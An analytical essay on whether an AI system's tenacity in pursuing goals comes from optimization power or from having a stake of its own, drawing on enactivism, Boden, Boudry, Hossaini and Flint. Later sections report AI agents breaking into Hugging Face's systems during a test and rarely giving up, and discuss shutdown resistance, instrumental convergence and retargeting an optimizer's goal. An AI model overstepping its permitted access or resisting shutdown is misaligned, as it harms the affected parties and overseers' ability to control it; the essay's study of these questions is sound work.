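# Optimization Power, Goal Origin and the Tenacity of Goal Pursuit

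## Stubborn pursuit, optimization power and the origin of goals

Living things and some machines reach particular outcomes despite interference. Philosophers have written about this behaviour since the 1940s, mostly calling it goal-directedness, and AI researchers study it to learn how hard a capable machine would be to stop. The two groups disagree about where this persistence comes from. Some writers attribute it to skill at searching and planning, while others think that only a system with something of its own to lose will keep pursuing a goal when doing so becomes difficult.

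A chess engine picks its moves by searching through possible continuations of the game. Its objective is to win, and if its opponent shores up the king's side, it searches the new position and attacks somewhere else. IBM's Deep Blue did this well enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) uses a bacterium swimming toward a piece of sugar in the middle of a dish as a standard example. Small random currents keep knocking the bacterium off course, but it keeps coming back. The bacterium needs the sugar to stay alive, whereas the chess engine will continue to exist whether it wins or loses.

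The disputed claim is that how stubbornly a system pursues an objective depends on its optimization power and not on where the objective came from. An objective here is whatever a system's search or training scores outcomes by, whether or not the system cares about it. Optimization power is how strongly the system steers outcomes into the small set that ranks high on that objective. If *p* is the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system brings about, its optimization power is log₂(1/*p*) bits. A system that reaches the best thousandth of outcomes has about 10 bits, one that reaches the best millionth has about 20, and each further bit halves *p*. The number depends on how one counts outcomes, so it works better for comparing two systems on the same task than for comparing systems as different as a bacterium and a chess program.

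Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to the claim in *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. This definition does not depend on whether the AI has feelings or where its goals came from. Daniel McShea takes the opposite side in *Machine wanting* (2013). He argues that wants and preferences are physical things, so no chain of pure logic can end in one, and a machine that runs on pure logic will never have motives or be goal directed in the way that a deliberating human is.

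### Reach and persistence

Tenacity is how hard it is to stop a system from reaching its objective. It has two parts, reach and persistence. Reach is the range of obstacles the system can get around. Persistence is how much effort it puts into an objective before it stops trying, measured in hours, calories, attempts or computation. Anyone who wants to stop the system must either find an obstacle beyond its reach or outlast it.

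Even very simple systems can have one without the other. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes a thermostat that switches on the heater below 70°F and whose thermometer has stuck at 67. The reading never changes, so the heater keeps running until a part fails or somebody cuts the power. The thermostat cannot detect that anything is wrong or work around it. The page also retells an observation by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. A digger wasp drags a cricket to the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre pulled the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported getting her to do this forty times. In a different colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

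The stubborn wasp was more persistent, but the flexible one was better at getting round Fabre. Both were feeding their young, so a difference in the origin of their goals does not explain the second wasp's greater ability. An old anecdote is limited evidence, and nobody knows what went on in either wasp's brain, but this is the right kind of comparison because the goal is the same and only the ability varies.

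Systems with large reach but little persistence are just as easy to find. A strong game-playing engine may be able to get past nearly any defence, yet resign as soon as it rates its chances below some threshold. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested for a related gap in language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, by measuring how far they use their capabilities toward a given goal. This differed from how well they performed on the task, and most of the models did not make full use of their capabilities. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may use more of what they have. Still, knowing what a system can do is not enough to tell how much of that capability it will use.

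*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) also treats persistence and adaptability as separate capacities, along with dexterity, and supposes that AI agents need all of them for long tasks. A simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and three other simple tests correlated above 0.8. These results support the distinction less than they seem to, because models that are better overall tend to be better at everything, and correlations this high make it hard to tell whether the tests measure different abilities at all.

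Philosophers of biology use the word "persistence" differently. For Lee and McShea, it is the tendency to return to a path toward the goal after a disturbance, as when a homing torpedo distracted by a pod of whales turns back to its target ship. They measure it as the bias toward the goal beyond chance. They also measure plasticity, the ability to find a path from different starting points, by how much more a system's path lengthens with starting distance than a straight line would. In tests on *E. coli* climbing a chemical gradient and a person following a heat gradient, the two seemed partly independent. Both count as reach in this report's terms, since neither measures how long a system would continue before giving up.

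Lee and McShea also mention that in one or two dimensions, with no walls or repelling forces, a system that wanders at random will eventually reach any given point. Such a system needs no steering to get there if it persists indefinitely, but it takes an extremely long time, which is why time needs its own measure.

The kind of claim in dispute depends on this distinction. If tenacity meant only reach, the claim that it comes from optimization power would be nearly true by definition, because a system with great optimization power brings about outcomes in a small, high-ranking set, and where there are obstacles it can only do that by getting round them. A critic who replied that a chess engine's goal is not really its own would not contradict that claim. It would not be entirely true by definition, because a system can be powerful under one set of conditions and helpless under another. For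 example, a chess engine does nothing about an opponent who cheats, which is one reason why *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on an AI discussion forum, denies that such programs are trying to win.

For persistence, the claim is substantive and could be false, because the definition of optimization power doesn't specify when a system stops. Two engines could run the same search at the same strength, one with an instruction to quit after a second and the other with none. Only evidence can settle whether systems with something to lose persist longer. They might instead give up sooner, since a living thing's effort uses up reserves it needs for other purposes, which gives it a reason to stop that a machine lacks.

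### Two senses of goal origin

"Where the objective came from" is also ambiguous. It can refer to who set the objective (the system itself, another agent, or nobody) or to whether the objective is part of how the system keeps itself in existence. Discussions of machines tend to conflate the two because a typical machine gets its objective from outside and does little or nothing to maintain itself.

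A person carrying out an order shows that who set a goal and whether the agent maintains itself are separate questions. An officer tells a soldier to take a message across a river. The soldier did not choose the objective, so on the first question he is in the same position as the chess engine. But he is also a living being who tires and could drown, so on the second he belongs with the bacterium. Delivering the message does not itself keep him alive. He obeys because of purposes he had before the officer spoke, perhaps earning his pay, avoiding punishment or staying loyal to the others in his unit.

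Conversely, a system can generate its own intermediate goals and have nothing at stake in them. When a chess engine goes after its opponent's queen, that aim comes from its search, not from a programmer who specified it for that position. Yet the engine's existence doesn't depend on capturing the queen or winning the game.

Experiments on people can vary who sets a goal by letting some participants choose their goals and assigning goals to others. But all the participants are alive, so we can infer little from these results alone about systems that have no life to maintain.

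People also confuse a machine's objective with the motives of its builders. *The Road to Wanting* illustrates the difference with Deep Blue. The engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion inside IBM, while the program searched the tree of chess moves. Knowing everything about the engineers' careers would not help anyone predict how Deep Blue would respond to an attack on its rook.

*Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness* (Gambarotto and Mossio, 2022) starts from a feature that organisms and artifacts share, which is that each exists partly because of what it does. A heart's beating helps keep alive the animal it belongs to, and a thermostat exists because thermostats regulate temperature. But an organism maintains itself through its own activity, while an artifact depends on a manufacturer who builds it for the effects he expects from it. An organism therefore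 has intrinsic purpose, because its own continued existence depends on what it does. An artifact's purpose is derived, meaning that it has one only because a designer or user gave it one. The soldier differs from the artifact because he would still have plenty of purposes without the officer, whereas the thermostat would have none without its makers and users.

### How a living thing comes to have a purpose of its own

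The fullest account of intrinsic purpose comes from enactivism, the view that mind and purpose arise from what living things do to keep themselves alive. It starts from Immanuel Kant's claim in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790) that a thing is a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". Each part of an organism exists through the other parts and for their sake. The parts of a watch also work for one another, but they do not make one another. Kant thought that human minds have to judge organisms to have purposes but cannot find out whether they really do.

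Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, drop this restriction. They argue that organisms really are natural purposes and that biologists can now explain what makes them so. Their argument proceeds in steps, and another author later completed it.

Autopoiesis is the process by which a living system continually produces the parts that make it up. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in Santiago, Chile, in the early 1970s, with the single cell as their model. A cell's metabolism produces the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that metabolism needs. In *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, Huffermann (2025) breaks the definition into two conditions, self-production and self-distinction. The network of processes has to regenerate itself, and it has to mark itself off from its surroundings as a distinct unit. A car factory fails the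 condition of self-production because it produces cars but not the factory.

The next ingredient is precariousness, the condition of a system that would fall apart if its own activity stopped. Unlike a rock, a cell has to take in matter and energy all the time to continue existing, and it keeps its form only by replacing the material it is made of. Weber and Varela take this idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who doubted that the concepts of feedback and regulation could capture it and described the existence of organisms as their own achievement.

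Water evaporates, rains down and evaporates again, but nobody wants to say that this cycle has a purpose. Gambarotto and Mossio argue that outside conditions, such as sunlight and terrain, are enough to determine the water cycle. By contrast, the structures that channel energy through an organism depend on one another for their upkeep, and the organism could not exist without them.

The enactivists derive a norm from precariousness. If a system's existence depends on its own activity, then some states of the system and of the world help it to continue and others endanger it. These states are good or bad for the system itself, whatever an observer may think of them. Sucrose, for example, becomes food when a bacterium swims up the gradient and uses it to keep going; being food is not one of its chemical properties. Weber and Varela accordingly find two forms of purpose in an organism, the basic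 purpose of maintaining its own identity and the sense it makes of its surroundings as things to approach or avoid. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* applies the same idea to organs. The liver and lungs depend on the heart pumping at a suitable rate, and the heart depends on them in turn, so the heart has a job that it can do badly.

Autopoiesis alone gives only a crude norm. A cell either keeps producing itself or dies, and the definition doesn't distinguish a thriving cell from one a minute from death. In 2005, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo addressed this gap by adding adaptivity. An adaptive system detects that it is drifting toward the limit of its survival and changes its state or behaviour before it gets there. A cell that simply withstands a sugar shortage is robust, while an adaptive cell moves away before its reserves run out, and conditions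 can be better or worse for it by degrees. A thermostat also corrects a drift, but keeping a room between 70 and 74 degrees matters only to the householder, since the cold doesn't harm the thermostat.

The weak step in the argument is the derivation of the norm. It is a fact of chemistry that a cell would fall apart without sugar, but the claim that falling apart is bad *for the cell* seems to go beyond chemistry. Supporters of the original autopoietic theory reject this step. *Living systems* presents that theory as strictly naturalistic, holding that natural phenomena simply occur and have no goals, and denies that the dynamics between organism and environment justify the enactivists' talk of purpose. Weber and Varela's answer, which comes more from Jonas than from cell biology, is that human beings are alive, know striving from the inside, and can recognize it in other creatures that struggle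 to continue. Readers who distrust that kind of evidence will probably conclude that the argument establishes self-production and precariousness but not purpose.

Enactivists have also extended the account beyond metabolism. Barandiaran and Rama hold that habits can form a network that maintains itself much as a cell does and has its own conditions of viability. This helps explain the case of a hunger striker, whose goal works against her bodily survival but may sustain the person she takes herself to be. It also makes it less obvious that only living things can have intrinsic purpose. Huffermann, who defends the enactive approach, holds that an agent need not in principle be a biological individual.

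Even if every step holds, the argument only establishes who or what a purpose belongs to. It doesn't show how many obstacles the bacterium can get past or how long it will try. Barandiaran and Rama come closest to addressing how long it will try. One of their minimal requirements for genuine goal-directed behaviour is that it ends meaningfully, in success, persistence that is sensitive to the goal, or "coherent abandonment". On this view, a system that never gives up is less goal-directed than one that gives up for a reason.

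### Four systems on two axes

Goal origin and tenacity are separate axes, and each has two parts. The placements below are rough.

| System | Who set the objective | Does its existence depend on the pursuit? | Reach | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Manufacturer and householder | Only through an owner who might replace it | Tiny: changes in temperature that the equipment can offset | No limit while the power lasts |
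| Chess engine | Programmers | Only through its users | Huge on the board, none off it | Until the game ends or the clock runs out |
| Bacterium | Nobody | Yes | Small: currents, different starting points | As long as its energy lasts |
| Person | The person or somebody else | Yes for the person's purposes as a whole, not for each one | The widest of the four | Anything from a minute to a lifetime |

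Reach does not follow goal origin here. The thermostat and the bacterium both have little reach, though the thermostat's purpose is derived and the bacterium's is intrinsic, and the engine gets past far more obstacles on its board than the bacterium does in its dish. Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence, however. The person has both a life to maintain and a very large brain, and the table does not show which of them accounts for the person's wide reach.

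Neither side can easily explain persistence. The thermostat has nothing at stake but never abandons its objective, so a system can be persistent without having a life of its own. Optimization power can't explain the thermostat's persistence either, because the thermostat has hardly any. It keeps heating because its makers gave it no stopping rule, meaning nothing that determines when it should abandon the objective.

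## The case that a system with nothing at stake will not persist

A thermostat keeps regulating temperature with nothing at stake, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that persistence requires a stake. But hardly anyone has explicitly argued that a machine will give up. Writers usually defend a related claim. Some argue that nothing matters to a machine, others that evolution gave animals a kind of goal that engineers have no reason to build. Both arguments need a further step to reach a conclusion about persistence, and writers seldom state it.

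### Machines that do not care

Hans Jonas, whose view of life as precarious Weber and Varela adopted, drew the basic distinction while criticizing cybernetics, the mid-century science of feedback and control. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had described a torpedo that homes in on its target as a purposeful machine. Jonas replied in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that they had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the crew that fires it. He pointed out that a feedback mechanism exists just as much at rest as when it is running, whereas an animal must stay active to stay in existence.

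This difference does bear on persistence, since an animal cannot stop all activity and survive. But it doesn't have to persist in any single pursuit. A fox has to keep eating, for example, but it can stop chasing a particular rabbit. To conclude from Jonas's distinction that a torpedo will turn aside when its target proves difficult, one would also have to assume that only a need can keep a system correcting its course. That assumption is false, because a torpedo keeps correcting its course without needing anything.

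John Haugeland, an American philosopher of mind, wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He thought that readers understand a story partly by caring about the things its characters care about, such as how they look to others, and that a program without such concerns would miss the point. He was predicting which tasks such a machine could do, since a machine that doesn't care won't understand, on his view, and so will fail at tasks that need understanding. Language models now answer questions about stories that the programs of the 1970s could not answer, so either they understand without caring or the tasks need less understanding than Haugeland supposed.

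The British philosopher Margaret Boden argued that robots "certainly won't want to" take over society, a line repeated in The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). Her reason was that nothing matters to a computer, because computers have no needs. Boden (2018), in *Robot says: Whatever*, compared AI systems to John Marcher, the central figure of a Henry James novella, who is helpful and considerate for years to a woman who, the reader finally learns, never really mattered to him. Marcher is peculiar among human beings, but Boden thought every computer is like him. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, which summarizes the essay, she pointed out that living creatures seek what keeps them alive and have mechanisms for doing so, down to particular hormones, while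 a machine's goals come from people.

Marcher is an odd choice of example, because he was attentive to a woman for years without caring about her. His case shows that steady effort toward something is poor evidence of caring about it. It doesn't show that a being with no concerns at all could keep up the same effort, since he was alive and had other concerns.

Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018), a reply on a philosophy blog, agrees with Boden that no computer of the time had anything quite like human motivation. But it objects that learning systems were already finding ways to cheat that the people who set their tasks had not foreseen. A self-driving car with a built-in goal of avoiding collisions might pursue it by forcing everyone else off the road, even though it wouldn't want to do this in Boden's sense.

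Inman Harvey (2024), who works on artificial life, draws a conclusion like Boden's from the history of the field. Engineers have overwhelmingly built tools, which have no motivations of their own, so he thinks any blame for a catastrophe would fall on human users, while "the robots could not care less". He may well be right about blame, but that would not make the catastrophe easier to stop, just as a forest fire is no easier to put out when a camper is to blame for leaving a campfire burning.

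### From not caring to giving up

Even if Boden and Harvey are right about every existing machine, the conclusion about persistence still needs the premise that a system keeps trying only while the outcome matters to it. This is roughly true of animals. A hungry animal starts looking for food without being told to. If a predator interrupts the search, the animal resumes it afterwards because it is still hungry. Once it has eaten, its hunger fades and it stops searching.

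In a machine, different things do these jobs. A user or a programmer starts it. A typical program then repeatedly checks whether it has met its objective and acts again if it hasn't. A script that tries to download a file every ten seconds until it succeeds will make about 260,000 attempts if the server is down for a month, even though it doesn't care about the file. Like the thermostat, it has no rule for giving up unless its programmer adds one.

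Indifference also removes reasons to stop. If nothing matters to the script, then failing to get the file doesn't matter to it, but neither do the wasted month and electricity. A person who stopped caring about the file would have less reason to continue, but she would still have reasons to stop, such as boredom and the other things she could be doing. The script has neither kind of reason, so predicting whether it will persist requires knowing how it works, not just that nothing matters to it.

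*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a Quillette essay by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, opens with Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling*, in which a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it because he has forgotten the spell. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves keep fetching water and the workshop floods. Boudry uses the story to introduce fears about machines that copy themselves, but it also illustrates persistence without concern, since nobody supposes that the broom cares about the water.

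The argument from concern is stronger when it comes to resuming a task after an interruption. Restarting the computer stops the download script for good unless the programmer set it to start again automatically. She has to anticipate the interruption, whereas hunger brings an animal back to its search for food even after interruptions nobody anticipated. Hunger can do this because the need outlasts the interruption, but a record of a task can outlast one too. An AI agent, meaning a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, can record its unfinished task in a file and read the file whenever it starts. It will then return to the task after any interruption that leaves the file and the agent intact.

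A defender of Boden might answer that the feeling of hunger or ambition does something that no stored instruction could do. *Meh bots* raises an old dilemma about this. If feelings help to cause behaviour, then they belong to the natural world and machines could in principle have them. If they don't, they can't explain why anyone keeps trying. But being natural isn't enough to show that machines could have feelings, since digestion is also natural and no computer digests. Perhaps the feelings that keep a person at a task depend on having a metabolism. Even so, this would only explain how people persist. To show that machines can't, the defender would have to show that nothing else does what those feelings do, and the download script already does a small part of it.

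*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that humans ended up with wants because a creature that keeps reorienting toward a target can achieve difficult things in a complicated world. On this alternative reading of the human case, caring is how evolution made humans persistent, and engineers might find another way to produce persistence.

The download script tries only one thing, so we can't learn from it whether a machine could find a new approach when its routine fails. That is a question about reach, and the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues separately that only living agents can cope with open-ended surroundings.

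### Wild goals and domesticated ones

Boudry's own argument concerns natural selection and doesn't depend on feelings or metabolism. In *The Selfish Machine?*, he and Friederich respond to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and power-hungry. Hendrycks relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Competing AI products meet all three.

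Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. The conditions don't specify who does the selecting, which the two philosophers consider the most important thing to know for predicting behaviour. Selection in the wild is blind and favours whatever helps a creature survive and reproduce, so it nearly always produces a strong drive for self-preservation. Dog breeders, by contrast, have often selected for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. AI developers likewise decide which systems to copy and which to discard, so present-day AI counts as domesticated. Systems that began copying themselves without supervision would "go feral", and the two philosophers agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous.

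Most of this argument concerns self-preservation, or whether a machine will try to survive and resist being switched off. Boudry also disputes instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to protect itself. Tenacity is a separate question, because a machine can be hard to deter from its task even if it lets anyone switch it off.

In a later essay that does bear on tasks, *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry distinguishes two things that people call goals: the bundles of non-negotiable drives that persist across contexts in evolved creatures, and the short-sighted, narrow, context-bound targets programmed into digital systems. In another essay, on the website Human Progress, he gives the example of a chess engine that is about to deliver checkmate. It will not resist being unplugged, although it can't win without power.

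That is true of chess engines, but it shows that their objective is narrow, not that they pursue it weakly. When a reader pressed him, Boudry described a chess engine as single-mindedly focused on mating its opponent within the game. The engine does not stop trying to win late in a long game. Human goals may carry over between settings more than the engine's objective does, which makes people harder to stop by changing the setting. But that difference is no reason to expect the engine to quit early in the one setting it was made for.

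Boudry also holds that machine goals should always be conditional and time-bounded, in force only while the system is running and subject to further instructions. In the Human Progress essay he suggests a clause that would set a system's reward to zero if it resisted shutdown. This is sensible advice to designers, but they would not need it if machine goals were bounded automatically. The bounds are stopping rules that designers can leave out or training can fail to instil.

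Domestication doesn't guarantee that a system will be docile or give up easily. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred some dogs to be vicious, and that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". By their definition, a military AI that its designers had selected for homing in on targets would be fully domesticated. People have also bred dogs for the stamina to pull sleds all day or follow a scent for hours, and AI companies have similar reasons to want machines that keep working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Its persistence helped it with difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to the model after finding new kinds of failure.

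Developers could also breed more persistence into AI than they intend. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. In a later reply to Boudry, they objected that breeders of increasingly complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour because they won't understand its workings. Boudry answered that dog breeders managed for millennia without genetics. That is true, but dog breeders could see when a dog wouldn't come back. A developer who mainly counts finished tasks will favour any trait that helps finish them, which often includes refusing to give up.

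The comparison with dogs is also a problem for the argument from concern. A sheepdog is as much alive as a wolf and has as much to lose, yet a trained sheepdog breaks off at a whistle. Both animals have intrinsic purpose, so breeding and training account for the difference. If Boudry and Friederich are right, having a life at stake doesn't settle how hard it is to call an animal off. They also hold that natural selection can act on things made of any material, so blind selection among machines would give them wild drives too. In their account, the history of selection matters, and life matters only because until recently everything with that history was alive.

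In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When a reader raised the case, Boudry replied that the agent didn't care about its own existence apart from the task, and that there was no evidence it resisted shutdown after it was discovered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents rarely "gave up", even on tasks that appeared impossible. Both accounts can be true. If they are, the agents showed no sign of trying to preserve themselves yet were extremely persistent at their work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system needs something at stake to persist.

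Someone could reply that the models learned from human writing and were imitating creatures that do have something at stake. Boudry similarly suggests that models could pick up an emulated self-preservation from human text, and that it might be impossible to tell from the real thing by behaviour alone. If models can pick up persistence in this way, living things would help explain how machines became persistent, but the machines would still have no stake of their own.

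Boudry also takes a point from Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI and nanotechnology. Many AI systems are loose assemblies of models that start up for a brief job and then disappear, so there may be no lasting entity to have a drive. This is a good reason to doubt that such a system wants to survive, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will stick to a task. A hospital can continue a treatment for months, even though no nurse is on duty the whole time, because each shift reads the previous shift's chart.

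### Machines that feed themselves

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, accepts that independent, self-interested agency has only ever appeared in living things, and treats this as a warning. He argues that intelligence does not in itself motivate behaviour, so a machine could become far cleverer than people without acquiring goals of its own. In organisms, goals come from the need to survive. He adopts a definition from systems biology, in which an autonomous agent is a self-producing system that can reproduce and capture energy to maintain itself. A bacterium meets this definition, but a virus doesn't because it is inert outside a cell.

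Bacteria and slime moulds had this kind of agency long before anything on Earth could think. Hossaini concludes that the nearer danger is a "biodigital agent", a machine that seeks energy and reproduces. He argues that such a machine could spread like an invasive species even if it were quite stupid. He proposes engineering standards against machines that harvest energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits of digital networks to detect any biodigital agents that have already emerged.

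This argument comes closer than the others to showing that self-maintenance adds to tenacity. The simplest way to outlast a machine is to cut off its power, and that wouldn't work on one that could find its own. But a machine can also seek energy to serve a derived purpose, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it returns to its charging dock. Readers of *Meh bots* disagreed about this example. One considered it exactly analogous to hunger, while another thought the robot wants electricity about as much as a tumbling rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill. Whoever is right, being able to recharge itself lets the robot work for longer towards its owner's goal of a clean floor.

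Hossaini's examples also fail to show that flexible behaviour requires a survival drive. He cites a crude robot from 1998 that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects with a simple neural network, and digital models of bees that solve counting tasks without any concept of number. The robot didn't produce its own parts or replacements, and Hossaini says that such machines receive their imperatives and energy from outside. He attributes their abilities to the way a body interacts with its surroundings. He may be right, but the machines had those abilities with nothing at stake.

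Reproduction would make machines harder to get rid of in another way. Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, and Boudry points out in Quillette that this took centuries of effort. Yet the smallpox virus isn't an agent by Hossaini's definition. Individual virus particles had almost no persistence of their own, but the lineage lasted because new copies kept replacing the ones people destroyed.

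Hossaini's proposed standards would make machines easier to outlast whether or not he is right about the source of agency. But they would have little effect on an agent in a data centre, where the operator pays for the electricity and may want the agent to keep going.

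## How search and replanning get a system past obstacles

A script that requests the same file every ten seconds will get it if the server comes back, but not if the file has moved to a different address. To find the new address, the script would have to try something other than the request that failed. Many programs can do this, and a familiar example is a car's navigation device.

Suppose a driver enters a hospital's address into a navigation device. The device has a model of the roads, a map with an estimated driving time for each stretch, which it uses to predict where a series of turns leads and how long the trip will take. It searches for candidate routes, scores each one against its objective of arriving as early as possible, and directs the driver along the route with the best score. If a bridge on that route turns out to be closed, the device removes the bridge from its map and searches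 again from the car's current location. It can repeat this for every closed road along the way.

A chess engine runs the same loop. Its model is the rules of chess, its candidate plans are sequences of moves, and its obstacles are mostly the opponent's replies. It usually can't follow a game to the end, so it estimates how likely each position it reaches is to lead to a win. It searches again on every turn, whether or not the last plan failed.

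Any part of the loop can limit which obstacles the system gets past. A device with an old map won't suggest a bridge that opened last month, and a search restricted to main roads will miss a farm track that would have got the driver through. Most searches skip most of the possible plans because there are too many to check. They usually examine the most promising plans first, although novelty search favours plans simply for being unlike earlier ones. The system also has to detect that its plan has failed, which the thermostat with the stuck thermometer could not do.

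The system uses its objective to score candidate plans, and the scores don't depend on where the objective came from. The driver may have typed in the hospital's address, a dispatcher may have sent it by radio, or a software fault may have filled it in. The routes get the same scores in each case, so the device finds its way round the closed bridge equally well.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the choice of a plan into a formula:

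agent's strategy = arg max *U*(*a*), over all feasible strategies *a*

A strategy here is a sequence of actions, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources for each action. *U* gives the value of the world's final state, and "arg max" means the strategy that makes this value highest. The agent's choice therefore depends on what it can do and on what *U* ranks highest. The formula has no term for whether an engineer wrote *U* or evolution produced it.

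This agent is an idealization. It knows exactly what every action leads to, so it never has to replan. Because only the final state counts, it will take a thousand extra steps for a slightly better result unless those steps use up something it needs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares in effect assume unlimited persistence, so we can't use their formula to predict when a real system will give up.

The history of an objective can still matter indirectly, through what it has left behind in the system. Squirrels are good at getting into bird feeders partly because their ancestors had to find food or starve, which shaped their brains and paws. A navigation device is good at finding roads because a company needed to sell it. But if two systems had the same model, search, objective and available actions, they would get round the same obstacles even if one had evolved and the other had come from a factory.

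### Measuring optimization in bits

Yudkowsky introduced his measure of optimization power in two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires ranking outcomes from worst to best and having some way to count them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. The fraction of outcomes at least as good, *p*, is two eighths, so the score, log₂(1/*p*), is 2 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since skilled work often achieves results that only a tiny fraction of possible outcomes would match. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone shuffling the letters of a book at random, who would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

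He also pointed out that a person playing Deep Blue can predict its victory much more easily than its moves. This is typical of a system with a large reach. An obstacle changes the path the system takes, often in ways nobody foresees, but has much less effect on where it ends up.

But the measure ignores effort. A reader of *Optimization* objected that if one disregards time and resources, the best method is usually to check every possibility. Yudkowsky's essay accounts for effort separately by dividing optimization power by the resources used. He calls the result intelligence, or "efficient optimization".

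This omission is serious for tenacity because a score in bits can come from persistence as well as from skilful search, and the score alone doesn't show which. A system that picks 1,000 outcomes at random and keeps the best will typically end up around the best thousandth, which is worth about 10 bits, without any skill. Doubling the number of tries adds about one bit. But blind trying soon becomes impractical, since 20 bits takes about a million tries and 40 bits about a trillion. A system that gets a very high score after a few tries must have some other way of finding good outcomes.

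The measure also ignores obstacles. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first gets a vastly higher score. The commenter added that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. To adjust for this by treating tacos as less likely in the desert, we would need to know how hard they are to get there, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

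*Towards Measures of Optimisation* addresses a different gap. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second-best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. Measuring how far each outcome is above the worst one could fix this. But then anyone can push the score toward zero by adding a horrible outcome that never happens, since nearly all the value comes from avoiding it. The post ends without a satisfactory replacement.

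### Measuring recovery from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) instead defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. The larger set is called the basin of attraction, after the way water anywhere in a basin runs down to the lowest point.

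Flint's simplest example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly nudges the guess to bring its square closer to 2. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and can still arrive at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The program does not recover from every number, although Flint says it does. From −1 it goes to the other square root, −1.414, and from 100 each nudge overshoots by more than the last until the program crashes.

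A bottle cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, a tiny part of the space they could otherwise occupy, so some definitions of optimization based on counting outcomes would absurdly class the cap as an optimizer. Flint's definition excludes it because a molecule taken out of the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

Flint's next comparison nearly isolates what search contributes. A ball will roll to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on its slopes unless a barrier stops it. If the valley also contains an intelligent robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The destination is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the robot's ability to find and carry out another way of getting the ball there. Flint calls the system with the robot more robust, and he measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system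 can withstand and how large they can be.

The robot also makes the arrangement fragile in new ways. Somebody can cut one of its wires, or change a few memory locations so that it takes the ball to the top of the valley instead. Flint calls it "retargetability" when a tiny change can give a system a different target. The retargeted robot will be as good as before at getting round barriers, which is good evidence that this ability doesn't depend on its having one particular goal.

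Nobody can do this to a tree, because its target isn't stored in one place. To make it grow leaves of a different shape, someone would have to change the genetic code in all of its cells at once. A tree can also recover from a lot of damage, and can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base. Flint considers whether natural selection is the optimizer here, and answers that it may explain how the tree came to exist but doesn't drive this tree's growth toward its full size.

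One way to stop a system from reaching its objective is to replace the objective, and that is easier with a robot than with a tree, so defenders of the living organism have a reasonable point. But the tree is protected by having a copy of its instructions in every cell. An engineer could also make a robot harder to redirect by storing its goal in thousands of places, without giving the robot any stake in the outcome.

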